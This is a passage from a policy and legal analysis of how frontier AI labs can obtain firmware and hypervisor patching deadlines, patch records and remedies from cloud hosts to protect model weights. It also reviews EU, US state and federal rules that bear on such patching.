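One server can contain firmware from many suppliers. The DGX B200 update, for example, covers parts from Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung and others. Even a very large customer can wait a long time for one of them to release a fix. Gupta and colleagues describe a bug in a supplier's network card that could cut off every server sharing the card, along with their management controller. Over 1,500 of Meta's racks showed the fault, and the supplier took 52 weeks to deliver a fix. For another bug, the supplier said the correct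 fix was "not possible" in its design, and a workaround took 22 months to reach the whole fleet. Meta had about 14 serious incidents involving suppliers' firmware in six years, with a median resolution time of 20 weeks. These were reliability faults, and suppliers may respond faster to security flaws. But a neocloud probably has less influence over suppliers than Meta does.

The lab cannot reasonably claim that the provider is in breach because a supplier is slow to release a fix. But if the remediation clock starts only when a fix exists, the lab could be left on vulnerable hardware indefinitely, much as FedRAMP's older rule on vendor dependencies allows. The clause therefore needs a separate limit. If no fix exists 60 days after the provider learns of a covered flaw, the lab could move its work to different hardware or reduce its order without a penalty. While waiting for a fix, the provider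 would still have to meet the mitigation deadline if a workaround existed.

The provider will object that this makes it pay for another company's delay. But it chose the hardware and can seek a matching promise from the supplier, whereas the lab usually has no contract with the supplier. If the supplier refuses, the provider and the lab could share the cost of moving.

The provider's choice of hardware also affects how often this problem arises. Gupta and colleagues report that a typical supplier's card relied on more than 170 firmware commands, while Meta's used fewer than ten because Meta moved most of the work into the Linux driver. Meta can fix critical driver bugs within days. Few neoclouds could design their own card, but before signing, a lab can ask how much of the server depends on firmware the provider cannot change.

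### Patching during an embargo

An embargo may forbid the provider from giving the lab details of a flaw. Under its *Security policy*, the Xen Project, which develops an open-source hypervisor, normally sends the details and patches to members of a private list two working weeks before publication. These members, which include hosting companies such as Amazon and Oracle, may tell their customers only that an issue exists, its reference number and the planned publication date.

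An AI lab could struggle to join the list itself. Xen accepts large organisations that use the software, but its rule of thumb for "large" is at least 300,000 virtual machines.

A lab can benefit from a deadline without knowing the details of the flaw. Xen normally lets members install fixes during an embargo, and its standard notice permits this even on public systems with untrusted users. A 50-hour rollout fits easily into two working weeks, so a provider could finish before attackers learned of the flaw. The deadline should run from when the provider has both the fix and permission to install it. If the project withholds permission, the deadline should run from publication.

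Providers sometimes have to restart customers' machines to install an embargoed fix. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* reports that, during an earlier embargo, some providers announced restarts before it was clear that the rules allowed them to. Xen's current policy lets a provider say that a restart corrects a security issue. The lab could require the provider to give this notice and, after publication, the full record, including when it received the fix and finished installing it.

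A deadline tied to publication might tempt providers to ask for later publication. Since January 2026, Xen's security team has controlled any late change to the publication date, so that members cannot pressure the person who found the flaw. Other projects and chip makers have their own rules, so the contract should require the provider to install fixes as early as each embargo permits.

### Shared hosts and updates that go wrong

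Other customers' contracts may prevent the provider from meeting the lab's deadline. If the lab shares a host with a company whose contract requires five days' notice of any restart, the provider cannot meet a 72-hour deadline without breaching that contract. The simplest solution is to give the lab its own hosts. Otherwise, the provider should promise not to accept notice terms from other customers that conflict with the lab's deadline. The lab should also ask which network cards and power supplies its servers share, since faulty neighbouring servers stalled Meta's updates.

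Providers also have good reason to fear a rushed update. Gupta and colleagues describe a driver update that overwrote settings in a shared network card and broke the isolation between servers on tens of thousands of machines. Restarting the machines and restoring the old software did not help, and engineers spent weeks repairing the machines one by one.

Updating a small group first limits this kind of damage. Meta (2024) describes rolling out upgrades in phases, withdrawing those that fail, and automatically stopping maintenance if it uses up the spare servers. The model clause's one-time 48-hour pause gives a provider time to do the same. To prevent abuse, the provider should have to show evidence of the failure to the lab and keep the mitigation in place.

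### Proving that the patch is running

The provider should be able to produce patching records easily. Every five minutes, Meta's monitoring system collects the versions of the network-card firmware, Linux kernel and main start-up firmware on each server, according to Gupta and colleagues. A provider with a similar system could give the lab the entries for the servers the lab uses.

The clause should require a record of the version that is running, not just the version installed. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains that new firmware often stays inactive until someone restarts the right component. A management controller needs its own reset, GPU firmware needs a full restart of the server, and some security and control chips need the server's power supplies disconnected. A provider that skipped these steps could report a fully updated fleet that was still running vulnerable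 firmware.

The lab can check some of these versions itself on bare metal. For the rest, signed reports from the hardware are better evidence than a spreadsheet from the provider, but older components may not support them. If the provider uses its own hypervisor, the lab can't learn anything from a build number unless it knows which fixes the build contains. An outside auditor could compare the provider's code with its records and confirm the dates without showing the lab the code.

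### Comparing the remedies

The lab needs a remedy it can use soon after a missed deadline, before it knows whether anyone has stolen anything. A graduated scale could look like this:

| Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|
| From the first day | The fee for each late server falls by 25% until the provider patches or replaces it |
| From the fourth day | The provider also pays an agreed daily sum |
| From the eighth day | The lab may move the affected work, and its spending commitment falls accordingly |
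| 30 days late, or a third missed deadline in a year | The lab may terminate the affected orders without another correction period |

*Service credits* reduce the customer's bill. At the on-demand price, a 25% reduction costs the provider about $530 per server per day, while stopping the server for an hour to patch it costs about $88 in lost fees. The reduction would outweigh the direct cost of downtime, but not necessarily the cost of hiring more engineers or buying spare servers. Cloud contracts often make credits the customer's only remedy, so the clause must expressly preserve the lab's other rights.

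The lab should not rely on withholding payment. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI forbids OpenAI from withholding or offsetting money it owes. Data-centre lenders have reason to want such a rule, because they depend on customers' payments. The lab can avoid this conflict by having the contract reduce the fee when a patch is late, so that the full amount never becomes due. The OpenAI agreement already cancels fees for services that CoreWeave does not provide during an agreed outage.

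*Liquidated damages* are a sum that both sides agree in advance, so the customer does not have to prove its loss. New York law, which governs the OpenAI agreement, generally allows them if the loss is hard to measure and the sum is reasonable in proportion to the probable loss. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is really a punishment. A lab could argue that each late day adds to its expected loss. If a theft would cost it $10 billion and each late day added a 0.01% chance of theft, the expected loss would be $1 million a day. But nobody has a reliable figure for that chance, so the companies should record how they reached their estimate.

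A *right to move workloads* reduces the danger more directly than any other remedy. Moving to patched servers at the same provider is quickest, and the provider should pay for it. Moving to another provider takes longer and may be impossible if no suitable GPUs are free. A lower spending commitment would still hurt the provider without requiring the lab to abandon the whole contract.

*Termination* is more drastic and usually slower. CoreWeave's agreement requires it to continue service for a transition period after termination, and requires OpenAI to keep paying. This protects OpenAI from suddenly losing its computing power, but like a bank leaving its provider, OpenAI stays exposed to unpatched flaws during the transition. A threat to terminate only the affected orders is more believable.

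A *court order* could in theory compel the provider to patch. Courts can order a company to perform a contract when money would not adequately remedy the harm, and the theft of model weights is a strong example of such harm. But a judge may hesitate to supervise technical work across thousands of servers, and even an urgent hearing could come after a 72-hour deadline had passed. The lab would have a better chance with a narrow request, such as an order to hand over patching records or disconnect a management network. The published OpenAI agreement has no clause in which CoreWeave accepts such orders. Such a clause would help the lab, but it would not bind the court.

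Ordinary damages after a theft are a poor substitute for any of these. The lab might not discover the theft for months, and it would then have to prove that the attacker came through the unpatched firmware rather than its own software. CoreWeave's agreement makes part of the claim easier, because it treats losses from an unauthorised disclosure of customer data as direct damages if a breach of confidentiality caused them. OpenAI would still have to prove how much it had lost, which would depend on who had the weights, what they did with them and how soon a newer model made them obsolete.

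The provider might also be unable to pay. CoreWeave's 2024 revenue would have covered less than a fifth of a $10 billion loss. If criminals used a stolen model to attack others, much of the harm would fall on people who had no contract with either company.

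## Laws and procurement rules that could extend this leverage to AI labs

A lab that negotiates alone gets only the terms its cloud provider will sign, but a law could limit what the provider can refuse. Lawmakers could regulate the lab and make it pass duties on to its cloud provider, attach conditions to what governments and banks buy from the lab, or regulate the provider directly. California, New York, Illinois and the EU already require labs to protect model weights, but none sets a patching deadline. The EU also requires cloud providers to patch within a "reasonable time", whoever their customers are.

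### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A company can show that it complies by following an optional code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure".

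The lab probably remains responsible for the security of rented hardware that it cannot patch, because the Act itself refers to the physical infrastructure "of the model", which describes a rented server as well as an owned one. A provider might still argue that "their" infrastructure means only what the lab owns.

An appendix to the code lists specific measures. They include "regular software updates and patch management", with no number of days. Many of the measures need the cloud provider's help when the lab rents its servers:

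| Measure in the code | Who has to act on a rented server |
|---|---|
| Software updates and patch management | The lab for its own software; the provider for the hypervisor and most firmware |
| A register of every device and location that stores weights | The lab, using location details from the provider |
| Restricted physical access to data centres | The provider |
| Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | The lab on its own systems; the provider on management networks and controllers |
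| Confidential computing, where appropriate | Both: the provider supplies and updates the hardware, and the lab checks it |

Confidential computing could give a lab some control without a new contract term. It combines encrypted memory with hardware-signed reports of the firmware a server is running. The lab could keep the key to its weights on a separate system that releases the key only to servers whose reports show current firmware. If the provider missed the lab's patching deadline, the weights would not load on the unpatched servers. However, the lab would lose the use of those servers, and the method would not cover any component that the signed report leaves out.

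Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For patching, the objective is to reduce the risk that attackers exploit vulnerabilities or run malicious code. A lab could therefore argue that isolating a vulnerable management controller instead of patching it meets the objective, much as a cloud provider can under FedRAMP's VDR rules.

A frontier AI lab that accepted a 45-day firmware delay would have to justify that choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models. The report must describe the attackers the lab is defending against and how its security measures would stop them. A lab that expects attacks by well-funded criminals would struggle to explain why the delay is acceptable.

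The Commission can enforce the Act's rules against the lab. From 2 August 2026, it can request information, obtain access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But neither the Act nor the code gives the lab a claim against its cloud provider. A bank can show its provider a list of contract terms that DORA makes mandatory, while the lab can point only to its own duty to have "adequate" security.

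### The three state laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws use much the same wording. Each applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the main security duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, requires the framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

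| Law | Difference in the security duty | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The lab describes how it "approaches" weight security | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | The lab describes "in detail" how it "handles" weight security | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator overseeing labs |
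| Illinois, SB 315 | The same wording as California, plus a yearly outside audit | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney general |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives 6 July 2026 as the date the Illinois act was signed. The account of New York's division of powers is based on PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), which appeared before the state's amendment was final.

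None of the three weight-security clauses mentions cloud providers, patches or contracts. The New York definition also leaves out companies that only host other companies' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models, so these laws may cover them as developers. Even then, Google's framework only has to cover Google's models, so Google would not break it by leaving Anthropic's weights on an unpatched host.

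SB 53 also doesn't make clear which weights count as "unreleased". The word could mean weights that the public cannot download, which would include those of every closed model a lab sells. Or it could mean the weights of a model that has not yet launched, since the law elsewhere uses "release date" for a model's launch. On that narrower reading, the clause would cover a lab's training servers but would stop covering a model's weights once customers started using it. The broader reading makes more sense, because a thief gains just as much from stealing the weights after launch. The EU code avoids most of this problem by requiring protection until the weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted.

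### How a lab could use its own framework

A lab can legally bind itself to a patching deadline, because all three laws require it to follow the framework it publishes. If a lab promised in its framework that exploited firmware flaws would be patched on every host within seven days, it would break the law by allowing 45. The lab could show the provider this published promise and explain that it needed the same deadline in the contract.

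But the lab would be taking a legal risk for something the provider controls. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not specify whether 1,000 servers patched late would count as one violation or 1,000. Illinois allows up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The lab might also have to defend its statements in court, since the laws prohibit materially misleading claims about how it follows its framework. A cautious lawyer would replace "within seven days" with "promptly", which would remove the bargaining advantage.

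Publishing a deadline could also help attackers, who would learn how long a flaw was likely to stay open. The laws let labs redact details to protect their cybersecurity, so a lab could remove the deadline from the public version and show it to the provider under a confidentiality agreement.

Illinois gives labs another reason to ask about patching. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor to report whether the lab has substantially complied and to assess its internal controls, including who is responsible for carrying out the rules among the lab's "employees, and its contractors". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as one of the main features Illinois added to the template it shares with California and New York. A cloud provider is a contractor in the ordinary sense,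 so an auditor could reasonably ask how the lab checks its hosts' firmware.

The Act requires the lab to give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, but does not require a cloud provider to open its records. The lab would need an audit right in its hosting contract to get them. If the provider refused, the auditor could note the missing records, and the lab would have to publish a summary of the auditor's findings within 30 days. Providers may prefer handing over the records to appearing in that summary, although the lab can redact sensitive parts.

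The state laws require labs to report stolen weights if the theft leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. A lab whose weights were stolen through an unpatched network card might therefore not have to report the theft until somebody had used the weights to cause serious harm. The deadline for reporting is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California.

### What lawmakers would have to add

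The simplest change would be a flow-down requirement, which would make a lab include certain security terms in its contract with its host. For example, a state could prohibit a large lab from storing unreleased weights with any company that has not agreed to fix vulnerabilities by a deadline, provide records of its patches and accept a penalty for lateness. The law would bind the lab, but the lab could then tell every provider that it was not allowed to sign without those terms. The lab could also enforce the contract itself, without waiting for the attorney general.

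New York is the most likely of the three states to introduce a patching rule through regulation. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White note that the RAISE Act gives the new office power to make rules. A further bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, would require the office to set minimum standards for labs' frameworks by 1 July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", which is broad enough to allow a patching rule. The bill was with a committee when it was introduced and is not law. It would require the office to consult groups including academics, civil society and model developers, but it does not list cloud providers. A regulator would need to consult them too in order to set a workable firmware deadline.

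A federal law could override all of this. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, and Pozza and colleagues describe New York's separate standard as in tension with the Trump administration's policy. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so federal procurement terms may matter more to a lab than state law does.

### Labs that sell to US agencies

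A federal agency can buy access to a lab's models from a cloud company or from the lab itself. Anthropic's models, for example, became available in 2025 through government services that Amazon and Google run under their own FedRAMP certifications. In that arrangement, the cloud company is accountable to FedRAMP for the hypervisor and firmware, while the lab supplies the model and has no say in patching.

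FedRAMP began giving priority to AI assistants in August 2025. A lab that obtains its own certification becomes responsible for its service, even though another company runs the underlying machines. The lab can rely largely on its host's compliance if the host is also certified for the relevant environment. But if the host is an uncertified neocloud that patches once a month, the lab would seem to be responsible for flaws it cannot fix.

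A lab could show a neocloud FedRAMP's two-day VDR limit for the most dangerous Class C flaws and explain that its own federal business depends on meeting that limit. This is stronger than citing "industry practice" because the limit comes from a public rule. But FedRAMP enforces the rule against the certified company, and the lab can act against the neocloud only if their contract contains a matching deadline.

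The rules also cover only the service that agencies use. A lab might run its government service on 2,000 well-patched servers and its commercial service on 98,000 others. If both services use the same model, a thief could steal its weights from either set of servers. The government's deadlines would protect government data but do little to prevent theft of the weights.

A standard clause in Defense Department contracts already requires a company that puts certain sensitive defence information in an outside cloud to ensure that the cloud meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. This flow-down requirement protects the department's information, so it usually does not cover a lab's commercial model weights, even if the department uses the model.

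Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 could fill that gap. Congress told the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into the department's procurement rules. The section covers model weights as well as software and data, and lists theft, tampering and supply-chain weaknesses among the dangers. It is aimed at companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under contracts with the department.

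Section 1513 sets no patching deadline, and it creates no duty for a lab until the department writes the framework into its contracts. Those contracts would also have to require labs to pass the terms on to their suppliers, because a neocloud that rents servers to a lab may have no contract with the department. The department could copy its existing cloud clause and add model weights to the information it protects. A lab would then have to obtain the required security from any host that stored the weights, including the hosts of its commercial service if the rule covered every copy of the weights.

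The department could enforce such a term by withholding payment or ending the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can also owe three times the government's loss, and insiders can sue on the government's behalf. A lab that had promised seven-day patching would therefore want evidence from its host before confirming in writing that the promise had been kept.

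### Labs that serve EU banks

A lab can also become part of DORA's system by selling to a bank. If the bank buys directly from the lab, the lab is the bank's technology supplier and the cloud provider is a subcontractor. If the bank uses the lab's model through a cloud provider's service, the cloud provider is the supplier and the lab is further down the supply chain. The bank then makes its demands directly to the cloud provider.

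Delegated Regulation 2025/532 governs subcontracting for services that support a bank's critical or important functions. A model that screens payments for fraud might qualify, while one that helps staff draft emails probably would not. Where the rules apply, the bank's contract must make the lab responsible for what its subcontractors do and require it to monitor them. The contract must also set the security standards that subcontractors have to meet, and give the bank and its regulators the same access and audit rights over subcontractors as over the lab.

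If a bank requires an AI lab to have serious hypervisor flaws fixed within seven days, the lab can promise this only if its cloud host does too. The lab therefore asks the host to accept the same clause. A large cloud company has probably already rejected or weakened similar requests from other banks. A neocloud that has never dealt with a bank may be more willing to agree if it wants banks' business. The seven-day deadline comes from the bank, because Regulation 2025/532 sets no patching deadline.

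The bank can enforce its contract with the lab, and the lab can enforce any matching term in its contract with the host. Financial supervisors' sanctions give the lab no additional claim against the host. The Commission could change this by adding a patching deadline to the matters that every subcontract must cover. The new term would still apply only to servers that support a bank's important functions, which would almost never include a lab's training cluster.

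### Duties on every cloud provider in the EU

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to cloud providers directly, whether their customer is a bank or an AI lab. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets detailed requirements for cloud companies, data centres and several other digital businesses. They must have procedures to ensure that they apply security patches "within a reasonable time" after they become available. They must also test patches before using them in live systems and check that they come from a trusted source.

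The duty covers the systems a provider uses to deliver its service, which clearly include its hypervisors. Firmware updates that fix security flaws should also count, because they are security patches in the ordinary sense. The regulation therefore covers hypervisors and firmware, the layers that matter most to a lab, even without a special contract or a regulated customer.

Its main weakness is the word "reasonable". A lab might consider three days reasonable for patching an exploited escape vulnerability, while its provider might defend 30. The provider may also skip a patch whose disadvantages outweigh its security benefits, as long as it documents its reasons. This exception is sensible when an update could break thousands of servers, but it leaves the judgment to the provider, which is affected more directly by the disruption of a restart than by the loss of a customer's model weights.

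National authorities can make the duty more precise in a particular case. Under NIS2, they may inspect large cloud providers and give them binding instructions with deadlines. The maximum fine for such a provider must be at least €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could order a provider to patch a dangerous hypervisor flaw within 72 hours and fine it for refusing. This goes further than DORA, under which a cloud provider can reject its overseer's patching recommendation without being fined.

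NIS2 gives a lab some information but no general right to enforce the patching duty. Where appropriate, providers must tell customers about a significant threat that could affect them and about steps they can take. The implementing regulation also treats a malicious compromise of customers' data as a significant incident in many cases, without requiring injury or damage to federal data. A theft of weights from a cloud host would probably qualify. The lab could report slow patching to the authority, which would decide whether to act.

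Location also limits the directive's value. The directive covers large cloud companies that offer services in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere, but it is much harder to argue that it covers a cluster in Texas that an American lab uses only to train models. A company might use the same procedures everywhere for convenience, but an EU authority would have trouble ordering a firmware update on that cluster.

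The Commission could strengthen the rule by replacing "a reasonable time" with fixed periods for a few dangerous kinds of flaw, such as escapes that attackers have exploited, and keeping the general wording for all others. It could also require providers to tell affected customers the date they fixed each serious flaw, which would let a lab compare hosts before placing its next order.

### Duties on the companies that write the firmware

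Even a strict patching rule for cloud providers would not help if the chip maker had not yet written the patch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses this earlier stage. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell hardware or software in the EU must address vulnerabilities in their products without delay, including by providing security updates. The Act covers firmware in network cards and lists hypervisors among the products that need closer checks before sale. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw.

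The "without delay" requirement is no more exact than "within a reasonable time", but public authorities can enforce it against companies that usually have no contract with the lab. A supplier that took 52 weeks to fix a network card, as one did for Meta, would find the delay much harder to justify if the fault were a security flaw. Labs outside Europe could benefit too, because a manufacturer that writes a fix for its European customers has little reason to withhold it from others.

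### Designating the hosts of frontier AI

Governments could also designate the companies that host frontier models as critical, as financial authorities have done with banks' technology suppliers. Existing tests for critical companies suit this purpose poorly because they mostly assess the effects of a service outage, and model weights can be stolen without causing one.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under the UK's network-security rules and let regulators designate critical suppliers. These powers could cover an AI host. But to designate a company, a regulator would have to show that the company's failure could disrupt essential services. A test designed for model weights would assess how much harm a malicious actor could do with a copy.

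In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train the biggest models, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. The bill did not require operators to patch within a set time, and the governor vetoed it. Lawmakers could still use it as a model, since it would have regulated hosts because of what their customers could build there.

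Any such law would need a workable threshold. The three state laws already use 10^26 operations for models, but a bare-metal host cannot easily see what its customers are training. A lab could reach that figure in about 29 days with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 290 days with 10,000, assuming each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A rule based on cluster size would be easier for the host to apply, but it would miss a finished model running on a few servers, where the weights are just as valuable. The law could solve this by requiring labs to tell their hosts, in confidence, which servers hold covered weights.

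Thresholds also go out of date. The people who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned in a statement that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the state's definitions every year. A designation law would need a similar review, or regulators might spend their time inspecting hosts whose customers' weights aren't worth stealing.

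### Why the bargain between lab and host may fall short

The main argument for regulation is that a theft would also harm people who are not party to the contract. On the figures used above to illustrate liquidated damages, each late day costs the lab an expected $1 million, so the lab should pay up to that much to avoid one. If a theft would also cause $40 billion of harm to other people, four times the lab's own loss, avoiding a late day is worth $5 million to society as a whole. The lab would therefore turn down faster patching priced at $2 million a day, even though the benefit to society would exceed the price.

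These numbers are invented, but the state laws reflect the same concern. They define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and expressly exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. They are meant to protect outsiders, whose losses a lab has no commercial reason to count in full.

The lab and its host may also both prefer to delay patching, because neither wants to interrupt a training run. Both could be content with a contract that doesn't cover patching. An outside rule is most useful in this situation, since neither party is likely to complain about the other.

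A common rule would also help with shared hosts, where one customer's patching deadline can conflict with another's notice period, since a law could override the notice period for everyone. This argument is much weaker for the bare-metal servers that frontier labs tend to use, because the provider can usually update one customer's machines without touching another's. It is stronger for firmware on shared network equipment, but not as strong as for shared hosts.

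Supporters of leaving the matter to contract can point to the bargaining power large labs have before they sign. A lab and its cloud provider can also revise their contract as the lab's systems change. Regulation moves more slowly. The New York bill, for example, would give the regulator until July 2028 to write its first minimum standards. The lab also knows which servers hold its most valuable weights, whereas a regulator would have to apply one rule to many different systems.

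Fixed deadlines can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problems first. A provider that is fined for each late patch has a reason to finish fifty easy updates before starting on one difficult firmware flaw. The US agency CISA recently replaced its uniform deadlines for exploited flaws with deadlines based on risk, and a statute that set one deadline for every flaw would repeat the mistake CISA corrected.

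This is a strong objection to detailed deadlines in legislation, but it does not show that contracts are enough. Labs have had large budgets for several years, and the published parts of their agreements still contain no patching deadline. If some labs have one in a confidential exhibit, a law requiring every large lab to have one would add very little to those labs' obligations.

The most promising law would therefore be a modest one that required a written patching deadline in any contract to host frontier weights. A default deadline would apply unless the parties agreed on a better one. The default could cover only flaws that let an attacker reach the weights, with a shorter period once exploitation had begun. The host would have to keep records and show them to the lab and a regulator. The regulator would also need the power to order an urgent fix, as national authorities can under NIS2,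 for cases where the lab and its host were both happy to wait.

The risk of such a law is that providers would treat the default deadline as the strictest they had to offer. A lab that might have negotiated a three-day deadline could be told that the legal standard is seven days. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting the default close to what the best providers already achieve, but they would first need to know how quickly those providers patch, and almost none of that information is public.
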